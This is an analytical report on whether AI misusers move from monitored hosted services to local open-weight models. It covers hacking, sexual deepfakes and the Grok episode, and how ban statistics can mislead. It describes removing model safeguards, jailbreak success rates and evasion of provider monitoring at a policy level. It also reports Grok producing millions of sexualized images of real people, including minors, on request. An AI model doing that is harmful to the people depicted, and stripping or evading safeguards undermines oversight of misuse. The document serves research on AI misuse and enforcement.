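It is harder to infer from the pornography case how many blocked AI users would go elsewhere. XVideos was free, needed no new skills and offered nearly the same product. A local model takes more effort and usually gives weaker answers, so a casual misuser is less likely to switch to one than a pornography viewer is to try another website. A ransomware gang, however, has far more at stake and would put up with much more inconvenience. Less strict hosted services resemble XVideos more closely than local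 models do, and the heavy use of DeepSeek among Chinese hackers is consistent with that.

The age-verification study also covers only three months, during which the alternatives stayed much the same. Open-weight models keep getting better, so someone who gives up after a ban one year may find a local model good enough the next.

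## What it takes to run a capable model locally

Forum members who looked into leaving hosted services in early 2026 estimated that a private, unrestricted model would cost $5,000 to $50,000, depending on how good it had to be, and take 3 to 12 months to train, according to Check Point Research. They admitted that such models "hallucinate a lot" without much more investment. More established criminals asked about processor prices, whether a local model's answers would be reliable, and whether its malware would get past current defenses. The seller of hacking tools had already decided against local models, calling them a burden.

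Someone who wants to run a capable model locally faces three possible barriers: skill, money and lost capability, meaning how much worse the local model is than the hosted model it replaces. These barriers have changed at different speeds, and someone who gets past one may still be stopped by another.

### The price of three set-ups

Part of the forum members' budget was for training, which most people can skip. Once one person has paid to alter a model so that it stops refusing, everyone else can download the result. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, at about $1,200. But every user has to pay to run the model.

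The main expense is memory. A model runs fast only if its parameters fit in the memory of the processors running it, so home users usually compress the model first, which lowers its quality somewhat. Heavy compression shrinks each parameter to about half a byte, so a model with 40 billion parameters needs about 20 gigabytes. GLM-5.3 has 700 billion parameters according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, so it needs about 350 gigabytes with the same compression.

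The smaller model fits on one gaming graphics card. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI put the price of the best one, Nvidia's RTX 5090, at under $2,500 in an analysis archived by Longterm Wiki. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so GLM-5.3 would need at least 11 of them, and perhaps 14 to leave room for the text it is working on. At that price, 14 cards would come to about $35,000 before the owner buys anything else. They can also draw about 8 kilowatts, more than four ordinary American household circuits can supply.

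A user can instead rent the hardware. If a data-center processor with 80 gigabytes of memory rents for about $3 an hour, eight of them would hold the compressed GLM-5.3 with room to spare, for about $24 an hour.

| Set-up | Model it can hold | Cost of processors | Cost of a ten-hour job |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One gaming processor in a home computer | 40 billion parameters | $2,500 | $1 |
| Eight rented processors | 700 billion parameters | none | $240 |
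| Fourteen gaming processors | 700 billion parameters | $35,000 | $14 |

For machines the user owns, the last column shows the cost of electricity at 17 cents a kilowatt-hour. Buying the large machine becomes cheaper than renting only after about two months of non-stop use, so an occasional user would rent, even though renting leaves a billing record.

These are rough estimates, based on a 2025 hardware price and an assumed rent. If gaming processors now cost twice as much, the one in the home computer would cost $5,000 and those in the large machine $70,000. A student might then be unable to afford even the small set-up, but the increase would matter much less to a gang hoping for a $500,000 ransom.

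The forum members' range looks reasonable by comparison. Its lower end would buy a good home computer, and its upper end would buy enough gaming processors to hold one of the largest open-weight models. Amazon's Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters and would need at least 18 of these processors, which would cost $45,000 at the 2025 price.

### Why hosted access is usually cheaper

Someone who rents or owns a machine alone pays for it even when it is idle, whereas a hosted service shares each machine among many customers. Hosted versions of open-weight models can be cheap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis, the UK government's AI Security Institute priced a simulated attack that used 100 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. At the developers' own prices, the attack cost about $85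 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight models.

That price helps explain why TeamT5 found state-backed hackers settling for DeepSeek. Better models are also fairly cheap. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output for its best model, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who only wants a cheap or lenient model therefore has little financial reason to run one privately. The extra money buys privacy and a model that no company can take away.

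Difficult attacks can cost much more than a single test run. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A ransomware gang could easily afford that, but it is five weeks' income for the small scammer who makes $200 a week.

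Hardware requirements have changed as well as prices. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a leading open-weight model of 2024, has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Ergo has almost three times as many but uses only about 55 billion per token, so it needs much more memory and roughly a seventh of the computation. So people who are willing to wait can keep such a model in ordinary computer memory, which is slower than a graphics processor's memory but cheaper per gigabyte.

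Slow output is acceptable in a conversation but a serious problem for an AI agent that works by itself for hours. At ten tokens a second, a machine needs about 28 hours to write a million tokens. AISI's simulated attacks allow up to 100 million. A model can read much faster than it writes, but a slow home machine could still take weeks to do work that a hosted service finishes in a day.

### How far behind open-weight models are

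Researchers usually express lost capability as a lag, the time since a closed model first performed as well as the best open-weight model. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines tests of general ability, to calculate how far behind open-weight models are. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

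The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. Release-day figures, which developers prefer to advertise, therefore make open-weight models look closer than they are for most of the time people use them.

Other general measures give slightly longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. The length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, which implies a lag of about 4.4 months.

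Mozilla also estimates that open-weight models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. Open models would catch up in about 11 months if both rates continued, but the longer record gives little reason to expect that. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025, compared with the four months it found the following May. Raschka estimates that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, about as close as Kimi was more than two years later.

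The measured lag of open models can depend more on the tests used than on the month of measurement. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so a criminal who chose a model by its public scores might find it less capable than those scores suggest.

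Hacking tests are more relevant to misuse. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The estimate comes from two kinds of test:

- On 70 short exercises, ranging from tasks for technically minded beginners to tasks for experts with ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. This was true at every level of difficulty.
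- On a simulated company network, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.

AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than exercises. The longer lag on the networks still makes sense, since one early mistake in a long attack can spoil everything after it. The networks also had no defenders to notice the intruder, so neither test measures how often the models would succeed against a well-protected company.

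Barry's October estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of AISI's range. It uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, on which GLM-5.3 scored about as well as closed models had 6 to 7 months before. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then compared newer models on three networks with stronger security. Kimi, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as a closed model from June. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

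Even if local models always lag equally far behind hosted ones, they can become good enough for most crimes, because those crimes don't get harder every time a developer releases a better model. In the sorting model, a rise in V_L can therefore make people leave a hosted service even if the hosted model improves just as quickly, as long as it improves only in abilities they don't need.

### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

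A hosted model's advantage can disappear quickly, as the spread of one ability in 2026 shows. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on software by itself. The company thought the model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

Five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that comparable models were now available. GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks, and anyone could download it. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but they failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, and has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, but SaferAI had already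 found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks in its tests.

Vonk reports the scores from Anthropic's tests. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to build a complete attack from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the results don't establish that Mythos Preview was better. Both models failed most of the time, but that matters less to an attacker who can keep trying.

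Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 has a clearer lead. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, in the company's own tests, the model was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%). On ExploitBench, however, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Anthropic's success rates on ExploitBench were only 12% and 14%, so Z.ai must have run or scored it differently. It is therefore safer to compare models within each company's results than across them.

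Anthropic's second test also shows that capability can improve without new spending on hardware. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on it. GLM-5.3 did better, though it uses the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes the improvement entirely to further training. Someone who had built a machine for GLM-5.2 in June could switch to GLM-5.3 a few months later and gain an ability they couldn't have bought in the spring.

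### What fits on one home processor

All these comparisons use models far too large for an ordinary home computer. Someone with little money needs to know how good the smaller ones are.

The best available estimate, from Epoch AI in August 2025, is that a single top gaming processor could run models that matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It used four popular measures of general ability, which mostly reward good answers to separate questions rather than success at long tasks. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

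If the same lag applied in December 2026, a home user would have roughly what hosted services offered between December 2025 and June 2026. Mythos Preview came out in the middle of that period, so we can't tell from the estimate alone whether a home computer can now run a model that builds complete attacks. It seems unlikely, because even with no limit on size, it took about five months for a model to match Mythos Preview, and that model had 700 billion parameters, over 17 times as many as fit on the gaming processor.

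Models that run on cheaper devices are further behind. Tunguz, a technology investor, calculates that a model small enough for a phone matched OpenAI's GPT-4o about 23 months later on a test of short programming exercises. That model would be no use for breaking into a company, but a fraudster who wants fluent letters in Indonesian may need nothing better. The capability lost by running a model locally is probably no longer much of a barrier to producing simple text, even on cheap hardware, but for serious hacking that barrier has fallen mainly for people who can afford a large machine.

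### The skill that remains

Beginners don't need to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because thousands of uncensored models are already available. Several leading open-weight models also have weak safeguards as released. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help build software exploits, though they resisted jailbreaks better than those of other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

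Choosing a model still takes some knowledge. Check Point Research describes forum members giving uncensored models long lists of requests for ransomware, password stealers and phishing kits. The two models it names date from 2023, and much better models of similar size were available when members tried them. Some of the complaints about local models in early 2026 may therefore reflect poor choices rather than the limits of a home computer. Members also gave one another only basic advice, such as to write prompts in English. They discussed retraining a model for crime but rarely seemed to do it.

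People without the skill or hardware to run a model may be able to have someone else run one for them. Check Point Research saw early signs that forum members who ran local models were offering to produce forbidden material for others on request. Customers would have to trust a stranger with the details of their plans. Like the earlier "dark AI" products, these offers may achieve little.

Using the model's answers is the harder skill, since even the best scripts in BI.ZONE's tests of uncensored models needed someone experienced to repair them. Stronger models need less correction. According to Vonk, one of Anthropic's researchers had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour of their own time on it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researcher was a professional who knew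 which target to choose and how to tell whether the attack worked, so the experiment shows how much time such a model can save an expert, but not how far a novice would have got with the same machine.

### Who is still held back

Skill and money can partly replace each other. A skilled person with one gaming processor can fix a small model's mistakes, and someone with money but little skill can rent a machine to run a large model, which makes fewer mistakes. A person with neither is left with a weak model whose errors they can't correct. The exposed servers described earlier are free to use but don't help them much, since most of those servers also run small models.

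For someone with little skill or money, being blocked by a hosted service is a real obstacle to hacking, but a much smaller one to writing scam letters. These people are also the most likely to stay on hosted services and get caught there, which supports the view that enforcement falls mainly on the unskilled and the poor. That view is less well supported for crimes a small model can handle, because a cheap home computer can run the model, and the only reasons left to use a hosted service are convenience and carelessness.

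A skilled person with little money is in a better position than before, but still can't run the best open-weight models at home for long tasks. They could rent processors for 48 hours for about $1,150 at the assumed price, but that would leave a payment record. The Changsha undergraduates whom Anthropic banned may have been in roughly this position. For people like them, money is now probably a greater barrier than knowledge.

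Well-funded experts can get past both barriers. The local models they use are a few months behind hosted ones. That gap matters if they need to find flaws before defenders with newer models do, but hardly matters if their victims are slow to install updates. The tool seller's verdict was reasonable in early 2026, but it predates GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A well-funded gang making the same comparison now would find the local model far more productive than the seller did. Convenience and low price would be stronger reasons to stay with hosted services than the lack of a capable local model.

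## Sexual image abuse, where local tools are well established

Hackers often stay with hosted services because they are cheaper and better than what they could run at home. People who make fake sexual images of others have less reason to stay, because adequate image models have run on ordinary computers for years. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the release of open-weight image models in 2021–2022 as a step-change that allowed much wider misuse. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that a home computer was enough even to adapt a model to depict a particular person. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that video takes more computing power, which many users still lack.

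Mistakes also matter less here than in hacking, where one early mistake can ruin a long attack. Someone making images can discard the failures and keep the one that looks real.

Penalties differ too, at least for images of children. In the sorting model, suppose a careless hosted service refuses nothing, so it is worth the full 100, and identifies one misuser in a hundred. If being identified means losing an account worth 50, the expected loss is only 0.5. If it means prison, which we might count as a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is 100 and the hosted service is worth nothing. A local model worth 60 is then the better choice even for an unskilled person, because it is still worth 20 after subtracting 40 for the trouble of running it.

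### Offenders who target children

Offenders on some dark-web forums seem to avoid hosted AI services because a company could keep records and trace them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, has seen forum members warn each other about this risk. Some forums ban members who try to use hosted services to make abuse images. The foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open models "the tool of choice" for making these images.

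This is clearer evidence of displacement than anything in the hacking cases. These offenders avoid hosted services from the start because they expect monitoring, so the evidence doesn't depend on anyone being banned. A provider that finds few of them among its users has probably deterred them from using its service, but not from making images.

Forum members also adapt models and pass them on. In December 2025, the foundation's analysts found 202 models on a single forum, including some that depicted identified victims of abuse. Skilled makers gain a following there and mostly share their work for free, while people on the open web advertise such work for sale. One offender described many hours of practice before getting good results, so skill still matters, but a beginner can use what others have made.

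In 2025, analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443. These figures include only the material that analysts found. Analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or file data indicates this, so they may be counting some of the most convincing fakes as photographs.

An earlier study by Deanna Davy and Sam Lundrigan of Anglia Ruskin University analyzed a year of dark-web forum chats, which their institute, IPPPRI, collected in January 2024 with a keyword search. According to the BBC's *Growing demand on the dark web for AI abuse images*, forum members were teaching themselves to make abuse images using online guides and each other's advice. Hughes, Collier and Thomas cite the study in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* as evidence that these communities retrain models partly to get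 around built-in restrictions.

Both sources rely heavily on dark-web forums, whose members have taken steps to stay anonymous. Less careful offenders may behave differently. In June 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation received its first reports of AI-generated abuse images on open-web chatbot services, which take little technical skill to use. Neither source estimates what share of all AI-generated abuse images comes from local models.

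### Downloadable models of real people

Adults are targets too, and there are better counts of the tools used to depict them. Hawkins and colleagues searched a popular model-sharing site and found 34,439 models that their creators had labeled as depicting a celebrity. These models were downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of about 2,000 models of real people examined more closely on two sites, 96% depicted women.

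A small group posted many of the 34,439 models. Of the 2,804 uploaders, one posted 975 models, while almost half posted only one. The number of uploaders is a poor guide to the number of users, because people who can't adapt a model themselves can still download one.

Downloads are also an imperfect guide. One person can download many models, and a single model can produce any number of images, many of which may not be sexual. About 15% of the models were tagged "sexy" and far fewer had an explicitly sexual tag, though creators had reason to avoid such tags because the site prohibits sexual depictions of real people.

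Cui and colleagues collected posts over 41 days in early 2026 from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users request fake sexual images, and identified 24,105 images and videos. A commercial detection tool attributed 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family of open-weight models, and two-thirds of the videos to a single open-weight video model. People could run all of the leading models privately, but some makers may have used rented machines or websites, since the tool estimates only which model made an image and not where it ran.

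Removing explicitly sexual models from one site seems to achieve little. Nearly all of those that forum members shared were available through one archive, and 63% of the models in that archive had been deleted from their original site at least once.

### The Grok episode

If local tools already met most of the demand for these images, relaxing the safeguards on a hosted service should make little difference. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, provided a rough test of this. Users of the social network X could publicly ask Grok to alter a photograph, and Grok would post the result. In late December 2025, people began flooding it with requests to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis.

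Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The newspaper used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the total were sexualized images of women.

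The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition of sexualized images that included men, children and people in swimwear. From a random sample of 20,000 images, it estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualized images in 11 days. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, which would mean about 23,000 in all. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group didn't look at users' requests, so it couldn't tell altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented people. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined another sample of more than 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing.

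On January 8 or 9, X announced that only paying users could create or edit images, but The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that others still could. Such a rule restricts people based on whether they pay rather than how they behave, although it does attach a payment record to each request. The following week, X said it would stop Grok's public account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing.

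*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) measured what remained in a sample of two million public conversations with Grok from February 19 to March 27. A local AI model screened the roughly 50,000 conversations in which Grok had made an image, and a person checked every case the model flagged. In 1,526 of these image conversations, or 3.05%, a user had asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had complied. Excluding 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person pictured lowers the share to 2.94%.

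| Source | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Conger and colleagues | December 31–January 8 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29–January 8 | Sexualized images of anyone | 65% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | February 19–March 27 | Requests to sexualize a real person that Grok carried out | 3% of conversations with images |

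The fall from roughly half to 3% overstates the effect of the limits, because the last study used a much narrower definition and would have counted fewer cases in January too. It also excluded 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available, perhaps because X or the users had removed them. If all of those had been abusive, the share would have been 5.8%. Even so, the total number of images fell significantly after the first limit, and Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis after the second.

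Some of the misuse may have moved to Grok's own app and website, where the January limits didn't apply and users could still make sexual content in private. xAI could monitor those users if it chose to, but outside researchers couldn't count them.

A few people were responsible for much of the remaining abuse. Fontana and colleagues found 839 users behind the 1,526 cases, and nine of them accounted for a fifth. That is about 34 cases each in 37 days, in a sample that covered only part of Grok's activity. All nine made their requests in public, so difficulty seeing what they did doesn't explain why they were able to continue.

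The surge is strong evidence that friction deters people even when local tools are good. Those tools had been available for years, yet one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos held only 43,000 at its peak in 2023. Many of the people who used Grok had probably never tried to run an image model. But weak safeguards weren't the only cause of the surge. It took off after Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini, and some users may have wanted the public humiliation, which a local model can't provide, as much as the image. Many of the pictures were also milder than those on specialist forums.

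Committed offenders against children seem to have been much less tempted to use Grok. In January, an offender on one dark-web forum shared 16 images and claimed to have made them with Grok, though the Internet Watch Foundation couldn't verify this. Three of the images were criminal under British law. Other members mostly thought that using Grok was too likely to get them arrested.

### Getting images from someone else

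People who can't run a model can ask or pay somebody who can. On the board that Cui and colleagues studied, users post a photograph and more skilled members make the images, apparently for free. The most active member produced 780 of the 24,105 items. Requests for images of non-celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one, and the researchers believe many of the targets were people the requesters knew.

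"Nudify" services run the same arrangement as a business. A customer uploads a photograph of a clothed person and pays for a fake nude. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an estimate that the market for such apps exceeds $36 million. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies to cut off sellers of these tools. Like a third-party host, the service would have a record of the customer's payment and perhaps the photograph, but it has little reason to report customers for using it as intended.

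These services require almost no skill, and an image can cost as little as six cents. A teenager with no technical knowledge can use them to do roughly what a skilled user does at home. The main difference is that the teenager leaves more evidence.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas proposed using such prices to gauge safeguards, since people pay only if it is difficult to make the images themselves. By that reasoning, a tool that anyone could use without training, like Grok in early January, should drive the price toward zero.

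Six cents a picture is 94% less than the $1 that the forum seller charged in 2023. The two prices come from different kinds of seller and may be for images of different quality, so the true drop could be much smaller. Better open-weight models or cheaper computing could also lower prices, even if hosted safeguards stayed just as strong.

A better test would follow the same nudify services through a sudden change in hosted safeguards. If those safeguards matter, the services should have lost customers or cut their prices when Grok became permissive, and recovered after X restricted it. If nothing changed, their customers were probably different people from Grok's users, or wanted more explicit images than Grok produced.

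### How offenders came to light

The published cases don't show prosecutions involving mainly hosted tools, the pattern we would expect if local use protected people from arrest. However, these cases often include more information about the evidence against an offender than about what first led police to that person.

*United States v. Anderegg* is the best-known American case. Prosecutors accuse Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man arrested in 2024, of making, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors and sending some to a child under 16, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026). The Justice Department says he used Stable Diffusion to make thousands of realistic images. He had modified the model, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* (2026), which suggests he controlled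 his own copy. Investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many showing child sexual abuse, The Independent reports. The case could come to light without an AI company seeing his requests, because the images prosecutors say he sent to a child gave the recipient and the messaging company a chance to report him.

In 2024, a British court convicted Hugh Nelson of using a computer program with an AI function to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images. He sold some online and gave others away, so other people knew what he was doing.

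A third case involved a hosted tool. In June 2026, a federal jury in Springfield, Missouri, convicted a man who had used an AI image website to depict female celebrities as abused children. In the Justice Department's (2026) account, the evidence that he had used the site this way came from data in images on his computer.

| Case | Where the tool ran | Evidence outside the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Anderegg, charged 2024 | Probably on his own computer | Messages to a child; images on devices |
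| Nelson, convicted 2024 | Probably on his own computer | Sales and free sharing online |
| Springfield case, convicted 2026 | A website | Images and web searches on a computer |
| Operation Cumberland, 2025 | Not public | Distribution within a group |

In Operation Cumberland, police in 19 countries targeted a group that shared abuse images generated entirely by AI. By February 2025, they had identified 273 suspects and arrested 25. Europol, which supported the operation, said the lack of national laws on such images had made the investigation exceptionally difficult, so the law may explain the gap between suspects and arrests as much as technology does.

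Sharing images also exposes people who use nudify services and similar tools. In South Korea in 2024, Telegram networks circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes of people from the military and more than 200 schools and universities. More than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. In a 2023 case in Spain, authorities identified 11 boys who had made or circulated fake nudes of 20 girls. Young people may commit more of these offenses, or they may be easier to catch because they share the images with classmates who recognize the victims.

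Victims can report an image no matter what tool made it. The British service Report Remove helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of those images may have been made without AI. Victims must also know that an image exists to report it, and Cui and colleagues found that fakes of ordinary people rarely spread beyond the thread where someone requested them.

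The known cases therefore provide little evidence about local users who keep their images to themselves. Suppose 1,000 people make abuse images on local models and 100 of them share the results. If police identify 30 of the people who share, and find one who doesn't during an unrelated search, 30 of the 31 people caught will have shared images, even though 90% of the offenders never did. Judging from court records, running a model locally would seem to offer poor protection from police, although about 97% of these offenders would not have been caught.

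New laws don't necessarily curb this abuse quickly. Fontana and colleagues report that *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), a study of three forums for making fake sexual images, found that a new American regulation did not suppress activity there.

In part of the United States, some private users are now harder to prosecute as well. On August 25, 2026, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin upheld the dismissal of the possession charge against Anderegg. According to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the court relied on two Supreme Court precedents to hold that the Constitution protects possessing obscene images of invented children in one's own home. The ruling doesn't cover images of a particular real child, and the appeal didn't concern the charges of producing the images, distributing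 them and sending them to a minor. Prosecutors there can no longer rely on possession alone against someone who keeps images of invented children at home, so evidence of production or sharing matters more.

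## How unmonitored use distorts measured misuse rates

Police mostly find image offenders who share what they make, so we learn little from court records about people who use a local model in private. AI companies' published figures have a similar gap for every kind of misuse. A company can ban someone only if that person uses its service and the company notices the misuse, so its ban count depends on how visible misusers are as well as how many there are.

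### What a ban count is made of

Suppose we divide misusers into groups, such as unskilled and skilled. In each group, N is the number of misusers, h is the hosted share (the fraction who use monitored hosted services) and d is the detection rate on those services. If the provider bans everyone it identifies, each group contributes N × h × d bans, and the total is the sum over groups:

B = N₁h₁d₁ + N₂h₂d₂ + …

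Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Unskilled | Skilled | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misusers (N) | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Hosted share (h) | 95% | 50% | 86% |
| Misusers on hosted services (N × h) | 760 | 100 | 860 |
| Detection rate (d) | 40% | 20% | 38% |
| Bans (N × h × d) | 304 | 20 | 324 |

Unskilled people are 80% of the misusers but 94% of the people banned. They outnumber skilled misusers by 4 to 1, they are 1.9 times as likely to use a hosted service, and the provider detects them there at twice the rate. Together, these ratios give 15.2 unskilled bans for every skilled one (4 × 1.9 × 2). The differences in hosted use and detection therefore contribute about equally to the imbalance.

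A provider can't tell from its bans alone whether skilled misusers are evading detection or using models it doesn't monitor. In a population of 800 unskilled and 200 skilled misusers, it would ban 304 unskilled and 20 skilled people if everyone used hosted services and it detected 38% of the unskilled and 10% of the skilled. It would ban the same numbers if it detected 40% of the users in each group, but only 95% of the unskilled and 25% of the skilled misusers used hosted services. Better detection could eventually reach all 200 skilled misusers in the first case, but only 50 in the second.

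Even with some knowledge of the rates, the range of possibilities is wide. Suppose we were confident that the detection rate for unskilled people was between 30% and 50% and their hosted share between 90% and 100%. Their 304 bans would then imply between 608 and about 1,130 unskilled misusers. For skilled people, we might know only that the detection rate was between 5% and 40% and the hosted share between 25% and 100%. Their 20 bans would then imply between 50 and 1,600 skilled misusers. Unskilled people could therefore be anywhere from 28% to 96% of all misusers.

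Real ban totals are harder still to interpret, because they include some innocent people and count accounts instead of people.

### Bans can fall while misuse stays the same

Now suppose that 100 of the unskilled misusers and 50 of the skilled ones move from hosted services to local models. That leaves 660 unskilled and 50 skilled misusers on hosted services. If detection rates stay the same, the provider bans 264 of the unskilled misusers and 10 of the skilled ones. Bans fall by 15%, from 324 to 274, although all 1,000 people are still misusing AI.

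If those 150 people had given up instead of switching, the provider would still have banned 274. Its figures would be the same under complete displacement, complete deterrence, or any mixture of the two.

Suppose the provider also improves its detection rates to 50% for unskilled people and 24% for skilled ones. It then bans 330 unskilled people and 12 skilled ones, for a total of 342, which is 6% more than at the start. A journalist might report that misuse was growing, and the company might say that enforcement was improving. The company would be right about its own service, but the number of misusers outside it would have more than doubled, from 140 to 290. Skilled people's share of bans would also have fallen from 6% to under 4%, which could wrongly suggest that experts were losing interest in AI.

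Dividing bans by the number of users doesn't solve the problem. If the service had a million users, 324 bans would be about 32 per 100,000. If 500,000 law-abiding people then signed up, the rate would drop to about 22 without any change in misuse or detection.

The formula can rule out some explanations, because a detection rate can't exceed 100%. Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. If the number of rule-breakers and the share of them using hosted services had stayed the same, better detection could explain the whole increase only if Anthropic had previously caught no more than about 13% of those hosted users. That is possible, especially if the company started enforcing a rule it had mostly ignored, such as the one against use from unsupported regions.

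### Risk among banned hackers

The same reasoning applies to the kinds of people a provider bans. Among the banned hackers whom Guru and colleagues studied, the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from a third to 56%. Better detection may partly explain this rise, but only if it improved more for those accounts than for low-risk ones. If the mix of hackers on the service stayed the same, a riskier account's chance of entering the sample, relative to a low-risk account's, would have had to grow about 2.5-fold. That seems too large a change within a year to explain the whole rise, though investigators' choices about which accounts to document could also have made riskier accounts more likely to enter the sample.

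Guru and colleagues point out that hackers' requests for help with listing the accounts on a network rose by 8.9%, while requests for help with building attack tools fell by 12%. A hacker who asks for help with listing accounts is usually already inside the network, so we would expect this change if hackers were using AI for later stages of an attack. But we would see the same pattern if Anthropic had become better at recognizing those stages, or if people who only wanted simple tools had started getting them elsewhere.

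Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal logins or money, shows how easy it is to overlook the last possibility. It fell by 8.6% in the same data. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, takes this as a sign that attackers have moved on to more significant uses of AI. But small local models are good at writing convincing emails, so phishers are among the people who would lose least by leaving Claude. The firm warns that Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers do, since they may avoid monitored models. The data may understate the least demanding kinds of misuse for the same reason.

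Next year's figures will be hard to compare with these. Anthropic used the study to update its classifiers to better detect the highest-risk hackers. If the update works, the company will ban more of these hackers even if their number stays the same.

### Misusers who split their work between models

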